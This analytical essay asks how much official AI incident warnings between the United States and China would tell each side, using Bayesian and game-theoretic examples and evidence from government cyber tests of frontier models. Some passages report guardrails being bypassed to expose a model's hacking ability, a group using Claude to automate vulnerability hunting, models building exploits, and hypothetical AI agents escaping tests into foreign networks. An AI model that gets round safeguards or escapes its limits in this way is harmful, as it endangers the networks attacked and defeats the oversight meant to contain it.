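# How much AI warnings between states add to what rivals already know

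## What are AI warnings between states, and why might they tell a rival little?

An AI warning between states is an official message from one government to another about a dangerous AI capability or a serious AI incident. Earlier crisis diplomacy used similar practices, such as the emergency contacts that Washington and Moscow kept up during the Cold War. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI warnings. One view is that a rival would learn very little from these warnings, because each side already follows the other's most advanced systems by every means it has.

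Those systems are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Developers sell access to some of them and release others with open weights, which means they publish the model's numerical parameters so that anyone can run, test and modify it. The public frontier is the highest level of capability available to outsiders by either route. Unreleased models are those that a developer has trained, and may already use for its own work, but has not made available to anyone else.

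A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided. Governments already plan around such capabilities. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was working with the country's 11 largest banks to get them to patch vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown a jump in ability, and Bessent expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI.

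### Incidents and thresholds

A government could warn of an incident, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its intended limits. It could also warn that a model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning that the developer's own tests show the model can now do something dangerous, though it has not yet harmed anyone.

Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest model can take over a hardened corporate network with no human help. The model has never left the laboratory's computers, and no outsider has seen anything. A threshold warning could go out that day, while banks and power companies abroad still have time to patch their systems. An incident warning would have to wait until the model, or someone using it, had broken into a network or come close, and by then the victim may have noticed too.

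The earlier message is more useful to the receiver but more awkward for the sender, because it tells a competitor how far ahead the sender's laboratories are. The two messages can overlap, however. A government that reports an AI agent loose in a foreign network also reveals that the agent was able to get in.

Bessent's descriptions of the US-China channel are about serious incidents. He has also said that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A country could share all of its testing methods without sharing any results.

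### How the US-China channel came about

At first, the American side did not talk as if it had a channel in mind. The Daily Signal reported that in May Bessent doubted the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and spoke of building US practices and values into AI and then rolling them out to the world. By the summer, the two governments were planning a September round of talks with Bessent in the lead. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the governments would try to settle some basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model.

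In New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, after talks with the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

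President Donald Trump then hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington. Accounts of what they agreed differ depending on when they were written. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening, the White House published its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). On the 26th, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which otherwise found no major breakthroughs.

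A week later, Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). Yet both governments had just announced the idea. The presidents most likely agreed to have a channel and left the procedure for later, and the reports from November are consistent with this.

On 10 November, Bessent spoke in New York at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, and the Treasury released the text. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the two sides "expect" to establish a direct channel so that either can promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*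 (2026), says they had agreed to establish one. Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) mentions the new AI dialogue and its purpose of guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings, but doesn't mention a channel.

Bessent said the next meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. Reuters expected another meeting in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

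George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press in September that the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has made her own proposal for a hotline. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web.

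### What is settled and what is not

On the eve of the Shenzhen summit, the United States and China had settled only that there would be a dialogue and a channel through which either government could report a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of 17 November, public statements had not covered who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had asked for prompt notice, but his request set no deadline.

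The two governments use different names for the forum. Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue, while Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said that the leaders had chosen that term over "artificial intelligence". This may be branding, as the Trump administration prefers that term for the whole technology. But the difference could also matter if, for example, an official argued that an accident with a modest, two-year-old model, though plainly an AI incident, had nothing to do with superintelligence.

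The phrase "its models" raises another difficulty, because people outside a country can modify and use its open models. Bessent told Axios that his talks with He had covered out-of-control AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent also said he was worried about Chinese open models, which he estimated were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones and which anyone in the world can import without guardrails. If a criminal gang in a third country modifies a Chinese model and attacks a hospital with it, Beijing may be the last to find out. Nobody has said publicly whether Beijing would owe Washington a warning in such a case.

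A government can pass on only what it knows. American frontier models belong to private companies, and Bessent described the US government's reviews of them as voluntary, with a right to step in if a laboratory presses ahead despite safety concerns. If a developer has not offered a model for review, the US Treasury might have nothing to send.

### The redundancy argument

Suppose all of this gets sorted out, and an American official sends the first message. What does Beijing know afterwards that it did not know before? According to the redundancy argument, next to nothing. Spelled out, it runs:

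1. Rival states watch each other's frontier AI through many sources: released models, benchmark scores, research papers, spying, the copying of models, and researchers who change employers.
2. Between them, those sources cover what a warning would say.
3. They cover it in time, so that the warning does not bring the news forward by any useful margin.
4. A message that adds no facts changes no behaviour.

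So warnings neither give much away nor help much.

This argument is reconstructed from partial statements by the officials and analysts quoted above. None of them makes the whole argument, and some say things that conflict with it. Bessent's estimate of how close Chinese models have come supports part of the first two premises, because he put a number on a rival's progress before any channel existed. According to EconoTimes, the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thought that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. This supports the "gives little away" half of the conclusion for a narrow class of messages, but implies that other messages would reveal a good deal. Bessent's own case for the channel contradicts the argument, because there would be no opacity to move away from if each side could already see into the other's laboratories.

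The conclusion matters to both sides of the American debate. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that slowing down would help China catch up, and an official who shares that fear will want to know what a warning reveals. The first three premises are reassuring here because they imply that a warning reveals only what Beijing already knows. The fourth is discouraging for anyone who hopes the channel will prevent a disaster, since a message without new facts leaves everyone acting as before.

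One half of the conclusion can be true without the other. Anyone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth can conclude that the sender loses little by warning and that the warning still does some good, which is about the best result the channel's supporters could hope for. Rejecting the second premise leads to a less comfortable result, in which a warning is worth having because it tells the rival something new, and is hard to send for the same reason.

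Watching a model is different from knowing what it can do, so even the first premise, which looks the safest, is open to doubt. Bessent told Axios that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's account of what Chinese officials understood, and he was promoting a proposal. If he is even partly right, a government can have a model's full parameters at home and still misjudge it. Evidence on how much rivals learn from released models, benchmarks and papers therefore tests both this premise and the second. So does evidence on what spying, staff movement and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) add, where analysts dispute whether outsiders can observe an AI project at all.

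The redundancy argument depends mostly on its second premise, and how well that premise holds depends on how specific the warning is. A receiver's prior is the probability it gives to a fact before the warning arrives. Beijing might put 95 percent on the statement that some American laboratory has a model able to break into hardened networks, so a warning that confirmed this would hardly change its beliefs. It would have given a far lower prior to the statement that a particular company's unreleased model did so last week, by a particular method, because few people outside the company could even have framed it. Added information is the change a warning makes to the receiver's beliefs, given everything it already knows. It can be close to zero for the first message and large for the second. Unreleased models are the hardest case for the redundancy argument, but judging any of the cases requires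 measuring added information properly.

The third premise concerns timing, which can be a matter of days or hours. The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Foreign governments could learn that something was wrong without a diplomatic note, though they might have needed one to find out what it was. A full account that reaches the newspapers three weeks later satisfies the second premise but doesn't help a bank that lost its systems on the second day. Because the world heard about the incidents of 2026 without any official channel, we can use them to check directly how fast and how complete public information is.

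The fourth premise is a claim about behaviour, and someone could accept all the earlier premises and still reject it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack. If a Chinese security team found an American AI agent inside a power company's network, it would already know about the intrusion and have the logs and probably the name of the model. A call from Washington to say that the agent is American, that it escaped from a test and that engineers are shutting it down would repeat most of this, but it might still determine whether anyone retaliates.

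A defender of the argument can reply that the call did add a fact, that the intrusion was an accident, and that the second premise was the one that failed. The reply has some force, but it makes the argument much weaker, because benchmarks and released models cannot show what a rival intends. It also assumes that Beijing believes the call. Earlier warnings between states, which can be compared with what the receiver's intelligence services knew at the time, bear on this. So does the question of what changes when a fact becomes common knowledge, which in game theory means that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

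## How can the information added by a warning be measured?

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, has exact measures of added information. To apply them to a warning, an analyst must specify a fact in doubt, the probability the receiver assigned to it before the warning, and how likely the sender would be to issue the warning if the fact were true and if it were false.

In an invented example, the fact in doubt, F, is that an American laboratory has an unreleased model that can break into hardened networks unaided. If F is true, Washington warns Beijing with probability 0.8, and otherwise stays silent out of hesitation or secrecy. If F is false, Washington still sends a warning with probability 0.05, because a test goes wrong or an official misreads the results.

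### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule gives the receiver's belief once the warning has arrived:

P(F | w, o) = P(F | o) × P(w | F, o) / P(w | o)

Here w is the warning and o is everything Beijing's other sources have already shown. The new belief is the old belief multiplied by the probability of the warning if the fact F is true, and divided by the overall probability of the warning. The old belief, P(F | o), already accounts for those other sources, so any change from it is due to the warning.

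Assume for now that Washington's decision to warn depends only on whether the capability exists, and not on what Beijing has already found out. The warning is then 16 times as likely if the capability exists as if it doesn't (0.8 against 0.05), so it multiplies Beijing's odds that the capability exists by 16. If Beijing starts at a probability of 0.95, its odds go from 19 to 1 up to 304 to 1, which is a probability of 0.997. If it starts at 0.05, its odds go from 1 to 19 up to 16 to 19, or 0.46. The probability rises much more when Beijing starts out sceptical, but Beijing still thinks it slightly more likely than not that Washington is mistaken.

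### How many bits a warning conveys

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. For a fact with probability p it is:

H(F) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is the average surprise at learning the answer, where the surprise of an outcome is the logarithm of one over its probability. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certainty has none. Priors of 0.95 and 0.05 both have 0.29 bits, because the two receivers are equally sure of opposite answers.

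The obvious way to measure a warning would be by how far it lowers entropy, but this gives an odd answer for the sceptic. Moving from 0.05 to 0.46 raises Beijing's entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.99, so the warning would count as negative information, although it has just overturned a confident belief. The Kullback-Leibler divergence avoids this by comparing the two beliefs directly. With p as the prior and p′ as the posterior, meaning the belief after the warning, it is:

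D = p′ log₂ (p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

To calculate the divergence, we take the ratio of new belief to old for each possibility, take its logarithm, and average the results using the new beliefs as weights. The divergence is zero if the message changes nothing and positive otherwise. It is 1.02 bits for the sceptical Beijing and 0.06 bits for the Beijing that was already at 0.95.

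Saying that a warning moved Beijing by 41 points fairly describes the change in its beliefs, but is a poor measure of the information the warning added. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) proved that a measure of news matches its value to someone facing some decision if and only if it meets three conditions: news never carries negative information, news that leaves beliefs unchanged carries none, and the order in which someone reads several items does not, on average, affect the total. The Kullback-Leibler divergence meets these conditions, but the plain distance between prior and posterior does not, and neither does any other measure that behaves like a distance.

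### The average and the single message

Once a channel exists, the absence of a warning is also informative. If no warning comes, Beijing should lower a starting probability of 0.95 to 0.80, and one of 0.05 to about 0.01.

| Prior | What comes through the channel | Chance of this | Belief afterwards | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Warning | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | Silence | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
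| 0.05 | Warning | 0.09 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | Silence | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Someone judging the channel as a whole, before knowing what will come through it, needs the average over these possibilities. This average is the conditional mutual information:

I(F; W | O) = H(F | O) − H(F | O, W)

W stands for whatever the channel delivers, including silence, and O for whatever the other sources might show. The average information that W adds to O is the uncertainty about the fact that remains when the receiver has only O, minus the uncertainty that remains when it has both. This also equals the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences for the possible messages, each weighted by the probability of its message. Frankel and Kamenica show that average information equals the average fall in uncertainty for every measure of information that passes their test, provided it is paired with the right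 measure of uncertainty. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that measure is entropy.

For the sceptical Beijing, the average information is 0.0875 × 1.02 + 0.9125 × 0.03, or about 0.12 bits. Usually no warning comes, which confirms what Beijing already thought. A warning arrives roughly one time in eleven and conveys more than eight times the average.

A more reliable channel wouldn't change this pattern. Even if Washington always warned when the capability existed and never when it didn't, the average information gained could not exceed 0.29 bits, because Beijing had only that much uncertainty to begin with. An actual warning would convey 4.3 bits.

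The redundancy argument can therefore be true of warnings on average and badly wrong about the one warning that contradicts what the receiver believed. If an official reviewed ten years of messages and found that nearly all of them had confirmed existing intelligence, the official would have learned very little about the next one.

### Two sources can cover the same fact without being redundant

The second premise of the redundancy argument is that a rival's other sources cover a warning's content. This can mean that they already report the same content, or that they leave the warning nothing to add. Suppose Beijing has an agent near the laboratory who is exactly as reliable as Washington's warnings, and each source reports that the capability exists with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't. The agent reports that it exists, which raises a sceptical Beijing's belief from 0.05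 to 0.46. Washington then warns of the same thing. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, the warning raises Beijing's belief to 0.93 and conveys 0.75 bits, even though the agent had already reported its content.

Now suppose that the agent has copied the laboratory's test report, and that Washington based its warning on that report alone. If the test was faulty, the agent and the warning are both wrong. Beijing has no reason to change its estimate, because once it has the report, the warning is equally likely whether or not the capability exists. A warning is truly redundant only when this condition holds, and it usually doesn't hold if Beijing has only a rumour, a benchmark score or a second-hand account from a well-placed contact.

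A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell generalizes the condition. As Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, one source is a garbling of another if someone could produce its output by adding noise to the other's output, without looking at the fact itself. Blackwell proved that one source is at least as useful as a second in every decision if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The theorem compares sources for a receiver who can have only one of them. By that standard the agent and the warning are equally useful, but Beijing does better with both than with either alone.

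A test for redundancy has to compare all the information Beijing already has with that same information plus the warning. The warning is useless for every decision if and only if Beijing could have simulated it from what it already had.

Sometimes a warning reveals more when combined with what the receiver already has. Say that Washington refers to the dangerous model only by a code name, Heron. Beijing has a stolen list that matches code names to companies but contains nothing about what the models can do. Neither the warning nor the list identifies the company with the dangerous model, but together they do. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) describes a way to split what two sources convey about a fact into a part that both contain, a part unique to each, and a synergistic part available only when the two are combined. Conditional mutual information counts the warning's unique part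 and the synergistic part, but not the shared part. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) reports that there is no general agreement on how to calculate the parts separately, so the combined figure is safer to use.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, define two signals as substitutes if, in every decision problem, each is less valuable when the other is available, and as complements if each is more valuable. The redundancy argument relies on the assumption that warnings and spying are substitutes. With Heron they are complements, and better spying makes the warning more revealing.

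### Why bits are not value

If Beijing had thought 1,024 code names equally likely, learning that the model was called Heron would provide 10 bits of information, nearly ten times as much as the warning about the capability did. But without the list, knowing the name would not change what Beijing does.

The value of a message depends on the decisions it changes. Suppose Beijing can order emergency patching across its banks and power companies at a cost of $3 billion, and that this would prevent $10 billion of damage if the capability exists. Patching pays if the probability that the capability exists is above 0.3. Frankel and Kamenica give a rule for choices between two actions, like this one. The news is worth nothing unless the cutoff lies between the old belief and the new one, in which case it is worth the distance from the cutoff to the new belief, multiplied by the stakes.

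For the sceptical Beijing, the warning raises belief from 0.05 to 0.46, which crosses the cutoff, and is worth about $1.6 billion. For the Beijing that starts at 0.95, it is worth nothing, because the patching was already under way. Value and bits agree in these two cases, but they can diverge. If patching costs $5 billion, the cutoff moves to 0.5. The sceptic still receives 1.02 bits and ends up at 0.46, but that is now below the cutoff, so it rationally leaves the networks unpatched, as it would have done without the warning.

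A warning that adds few bits can still change a government's decision. Some measures, such as cutting every bank off from foreign networks, may make sense only for a government that is at least 99 percent sure. If Beijing were 95 percent sure, it would hold back, but a warning that raised its confidence to 99.7 percent would lead it to act, even though the warning added only 0.06 bits.

A source that provides more information in total can still lead to worse decisions. Rauh and colleagues constructed two sources about a situation with three possible states. One left less uncertainty about which state was true, but a decision-maker relying on it earned 3/8 on average, compared with 1/2 using the other. Much of its extra information concerned a state in which the choice of action made no difference. A rival's files on American AI could have the same fault if they contained a great deal about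 model architecture but very little about whether the power grid needs patching this week.

Timing creates the largest gap between the bits a warning adds and its value. The other sources, O, grow every day. Suppose a newspaper prints the full content of the warning ten days after Beijing receives it. From that day on, the warning adds nothing to what Beijing would have known anyway, and a historian measuring it at the end of the year would find that it added zero bits. But if the capability exists, and attackers have a 3 percent chance each day of getting into unpatched systems, a ten-day delay gives them a 26 percent chance of success. If a successful attack would cause $10 billion in damage and patches work immediately, the early notice prevents about $2.6 billion in expected damage.

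Early notice can also change what the receiver looks for next. In *On the voluntary disclosure of redundant information*, Banerjee, Breon-Drish and colleagues (2023) distinguish uninformative disclosures, which never contain anything relevant, from redundant ones, which later public information supersedes. In their model, a company's manager reveals that a short-term project exists, although the market will soon learn of it and its results anyway. The news makes early investors trade less aggressively, so the share price reflects less of what they know, and later investors respond by doing more research on the company's long-term prospects. The share price ends up higher on average, long after the disclosure has become redundant. This mechanism depends on share trading and won't transfer directly to governments. Still, a ministry warned early about a break-in capability will probably have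 its analysts investigate different questions, and their findings will remain useful after the warning has become redundant.

### A sender with motives

Governments choose when to warn, and the receiver knows this, so the example so far is too simple in assuming that Washington's error rates are known. If Beijing suspects that Washington sends alarming messages to make it waste money on defence, it might put the chance of Washington warning about a capability that doesn't exist at 0.4 instead of 0.05. A warning would then be only twice as likely if the capability exists as if it doesn't. It would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that the capability exists from 0.05 to just under 0.10, and the same message would convey 0.02 bits of information instead of 1.02.

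Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and the two want somewhat different responses. In the equilibria of their model, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and showed that the theorem still holds.

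In a standard numerical example, the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Beijing matches its defensive effort to its estimate of the danger, and Washington prefers an effort 0.1 higher than the danger warrants. Beijing can't take a precise figure at face value, because Washington would gain by exaggerating it slightly. But Beijing can believe Washington if it reports only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). If the danger is exactly 0.3, Washington wants an effort of 0.4. Reporting "low" would lead to an effort of 0.15 and reporting "high" to 0.65, both 0.25 away from what Washington wants. Washington is therefore indifferent between the two reports at the boundary and has no reason to misreport on either side of it.

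If Washington's bias shrinks to 0.02, the two sides can sustain five grades instead of two. At 0.25 or above, no grading is credible and the warnings convey no information. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that both sides would prefer the largest number of credible grades if they could choose before the sender learned the facts. This may be a reason to agree on a severity scale early. In this example, though, the grades are unequal. The lowest covers dangers up to 0.04 and the highest covers everything from 0.64 to 1, so a sender who tends to exaggerate can report small dangers more precisely than large ones.

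Some warnings can come with proof, such as server logs or samples of malicious code. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory on direct communication assumes either cheap talk or verifiable disclosure, in which a sender may withhold information but can't lie. Official warnings probably fall between the two. Beijing can't inspect an American laboratory, but if other states catch a government in a false alarm, they will be less likely to believe its next warning.

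### What silence reveals

A state can learn from not receiving a warning only if a channel exists through which one could have come. A channel can therefore inform the receiver even when no message is sent. In the invented example, if Beijing starts at 0.95, it learns more than three times as much from silence (0.20 bits) as from a warning (0.06 bits), because it expected a warning.

When a state can prove what it discloses, its silence can in theory reveal everything it withholds. Suppose Washington knows how serious its worst incident of the past three months was, on a scale from 0 to 10 with every value equally likely. It can prove the figure by opening its logs, and it wants Beijing to believe the figure is low. If Washington never opened its logs, Beijing would assume the average, 5. Washington would then gain by opening them whenever the true figure was below 5, so Beijing would take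 silence to mean a figure between 5 and 10, or 7.5 on average. Washington would then gain by opening them for any figure below 7.5, which would raise Beijing's estimate after silence to 8.75. This would continue until Beijing took silence to mean 10.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. He proved that the buyer will assume the worst about anything left out, which he called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters. Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

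A buyer knows that the salesman always wants to sell more, but a government might want its rival to think its laboratories are safe, formidable, or further behind than they are. If Beijing can't tell which, it can't tell what "the worst" would be, so it can't begin the chain of inferences.

Milgrom also assumed that the buyer can detect concealment, in effect by checking the statement "I have reported everything I know". No government can check that statement for another government's AI incidents. The sender may have nothing to report, or may itself be unaware of an incident. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about matters that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer, which Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed in 1988, is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one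 who has nothing to hide.

On the same 0-to-10 scale, suppose Washington learns the severity of its worst incident three times out of four and can't prove its ignorance otherwise. Unravelling now stops at about 6.7. Washington opens its logs for anything milder and keeps quiet about anything more serious. Half of all silences then come from ignorance, with an average severity of 5, and half from concealment, with an average of 8.3. Beijing therefore takes silence to mean a severity of 6.7, so Washington benefits from hiding only incidents above that level. The most serious third of the incidents Washington knows about never reach the channel.

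That result is troubling for a channel meant for serious incidents, and other frictions have a similar effect. Proving what happened is riskier when the logs that establish it also expose how a model works. In the model in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, inattentive investors don't fully account for a company's silence and treat it as better news than it is, which lowers the pressure on the company to disclose. A ministry that logs incoming warnings but keeps no record of the months without any would be making the same mistake.

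A rival's own intelligence can also affect whether it receives a warning at all. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that when proving something is costly, a receiver with better outside information can end up worse off because the sender discloses less. It found no such loss when hiding or falsifying information is costly instead. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) found that public information can lead a company's manager to disclose more. These are models of markets and experts, and their results conflict because they make different assumptions about cost. But they undermine the simplifying assumption that Washington's decision to warn ignores what Beijing already knows. Better spying could leave Beijing with fewer warnings, and comparing the warnings it received with its spies'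 reports would not reveal the loss.

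## How much do rivals learn from released models, benchmarks and papers?

The invented example depended on whether an American laboratory had a model that could break into hardened networks unaided. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a very similar finding about two OpenAI models. Officials in Beijing could read it as soon as everyone else. A warning might have given them the same news, so this should be the kind of case where open sources are most likely to make warnings redundant.

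### A finding that a warning might have carried

The AI Security Institute measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. In its earlier ranges, it planted a weak route for models to find. Its newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find a way in that the builders did not intend. According to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), the institute spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. Three OpenAI models attacked it.

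| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of a high success rate, even though the sample is small. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

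Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test conditions, several of which favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, and no security team was watching or responding. The models had no login credentials or internet access, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than planned, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. So the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could stay hidden inside a bank whose staff were looking for it.

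A warning could still have arrived earlier. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. On 17 November, OpenAI published a safety report that rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its own scale. An official who called Beijing on the evening of the 13th would have been four days ahead of the rating and 18 days ahead of the details. The extra time would have mattered less than in the earlier example of the ten-day newspaper delay, because attackers outside OpenAI did not yet have the model. It would mostly have let Chinese banks start patching sooner.

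OpenAI had said before it released GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it was hardly a surprise when the company confirmed that rating, its first at that level, in September. To reach it, a model must either produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that in expert-led testing the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel, and had built working exploits for them.

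By December, the institute was partly confirming what the developer had already said. Its confirmation still added information, because a government tester has no product to advertise. But any later official warning would have been a third source for the same fact.

### What Beijing had already noticed

Chinese officials follow this material. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote about AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of vulnerabilities, link them into attack paths automatically and complete complex hacks, and that this put China's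 critical infrastructure at risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, calls the article by Chen, the spy chief, a rare official one. Chen also had every reason to be well informed. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates him as calling AI the main arena of global technological competition.

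He could have drawn his description of the two models entirely from public sources. Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April. The AI Security Institute then reported that a preview version was the first model to finish an earlier and easier range, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covered the institute's finding that GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. In June, Li (2026), of the think tank China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, wrote in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* that Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities independently. Li dated the news to Anthropic's disclosure.

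Beijing knew at least what the article says. An intelligence chief would be unlikely to publish in a journal what he had learned from a spy, so we can't tell how much more his ministry knew. Newer models were already overtaking the two he named. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in the month the article appeared.

The earlier example assumed that Beijing put the probability that some American laboratory has a model with serious hacking ability at 0.95, which now looks low. If the right figure is 0.99, a warning would raise it to 0.9994 and convey about 0.01 bits, given the same assumed error rates for the sender. The redundancy argument is therefore correct about a warning this general.

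### What a rival can learn by running the models

Rivals learn less from reading about a model than from using it, and people in China use American models. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic published a threat report on a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to automate its search for vulnerabilities. According to Martin, the group included two operators Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and it found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A funded government ministry could presumably do at least as well.

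A rival would be using the public version, though, which includes safeguards. OpenAI keeps a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for security specialists it has approved, and monitors how they use it. A tester in Beijing who asks the public version to attack a network may get a refusal and learn little about whether the model could have done it.

Safeguards can fail, however, and rivals can then learn much more from the public version. Anthropic sells a widely available model, Claude Fable, alongside the more restricted Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers got around Fable's guardrails and exposed the underlying cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that the US government then temporarily put export controls on both models. If Amazon's researchers could do this, a rival's intelligence service might too, and others might not find out.

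The capabilities of open-weight models are much harder to hide. Testers can strip out the safeguards, attach specialised tools and run the models for as long as they like. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test by the American research group Epoch AI of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers of the Firefox browser fix security holes in its code before the corrected version reaches users. The model worked backwards from such fixes to the holes, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

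Washington can therefore study Chinese models much more closely than Beijing can study American ones. It can examine GLM 5.3 directly for as long as it likes, while Chinese testers have to send their questions to a company that can refuse them or close their accounts. Washington might learn nothing from a Chinese warning about what a published model can do. In this case Beijing itself could have learned from an American newsletter what a Chinese model could do, which makes Bessent's remark that the Chinese had underestimated their own open models a little easier to believe.

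Research papers overlap with warnings less than models do, because a paper typically explains how a developer built a system, while a warning would describe what the system can do. Papers help a rival catch up, and so help it guess what other laboratories will manage next. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 as a case of a Chinese laboratory turning to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. It is hard to say how much of DeepSeek's speed came from reading other people's papers.

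### How far behind are Chinese models?

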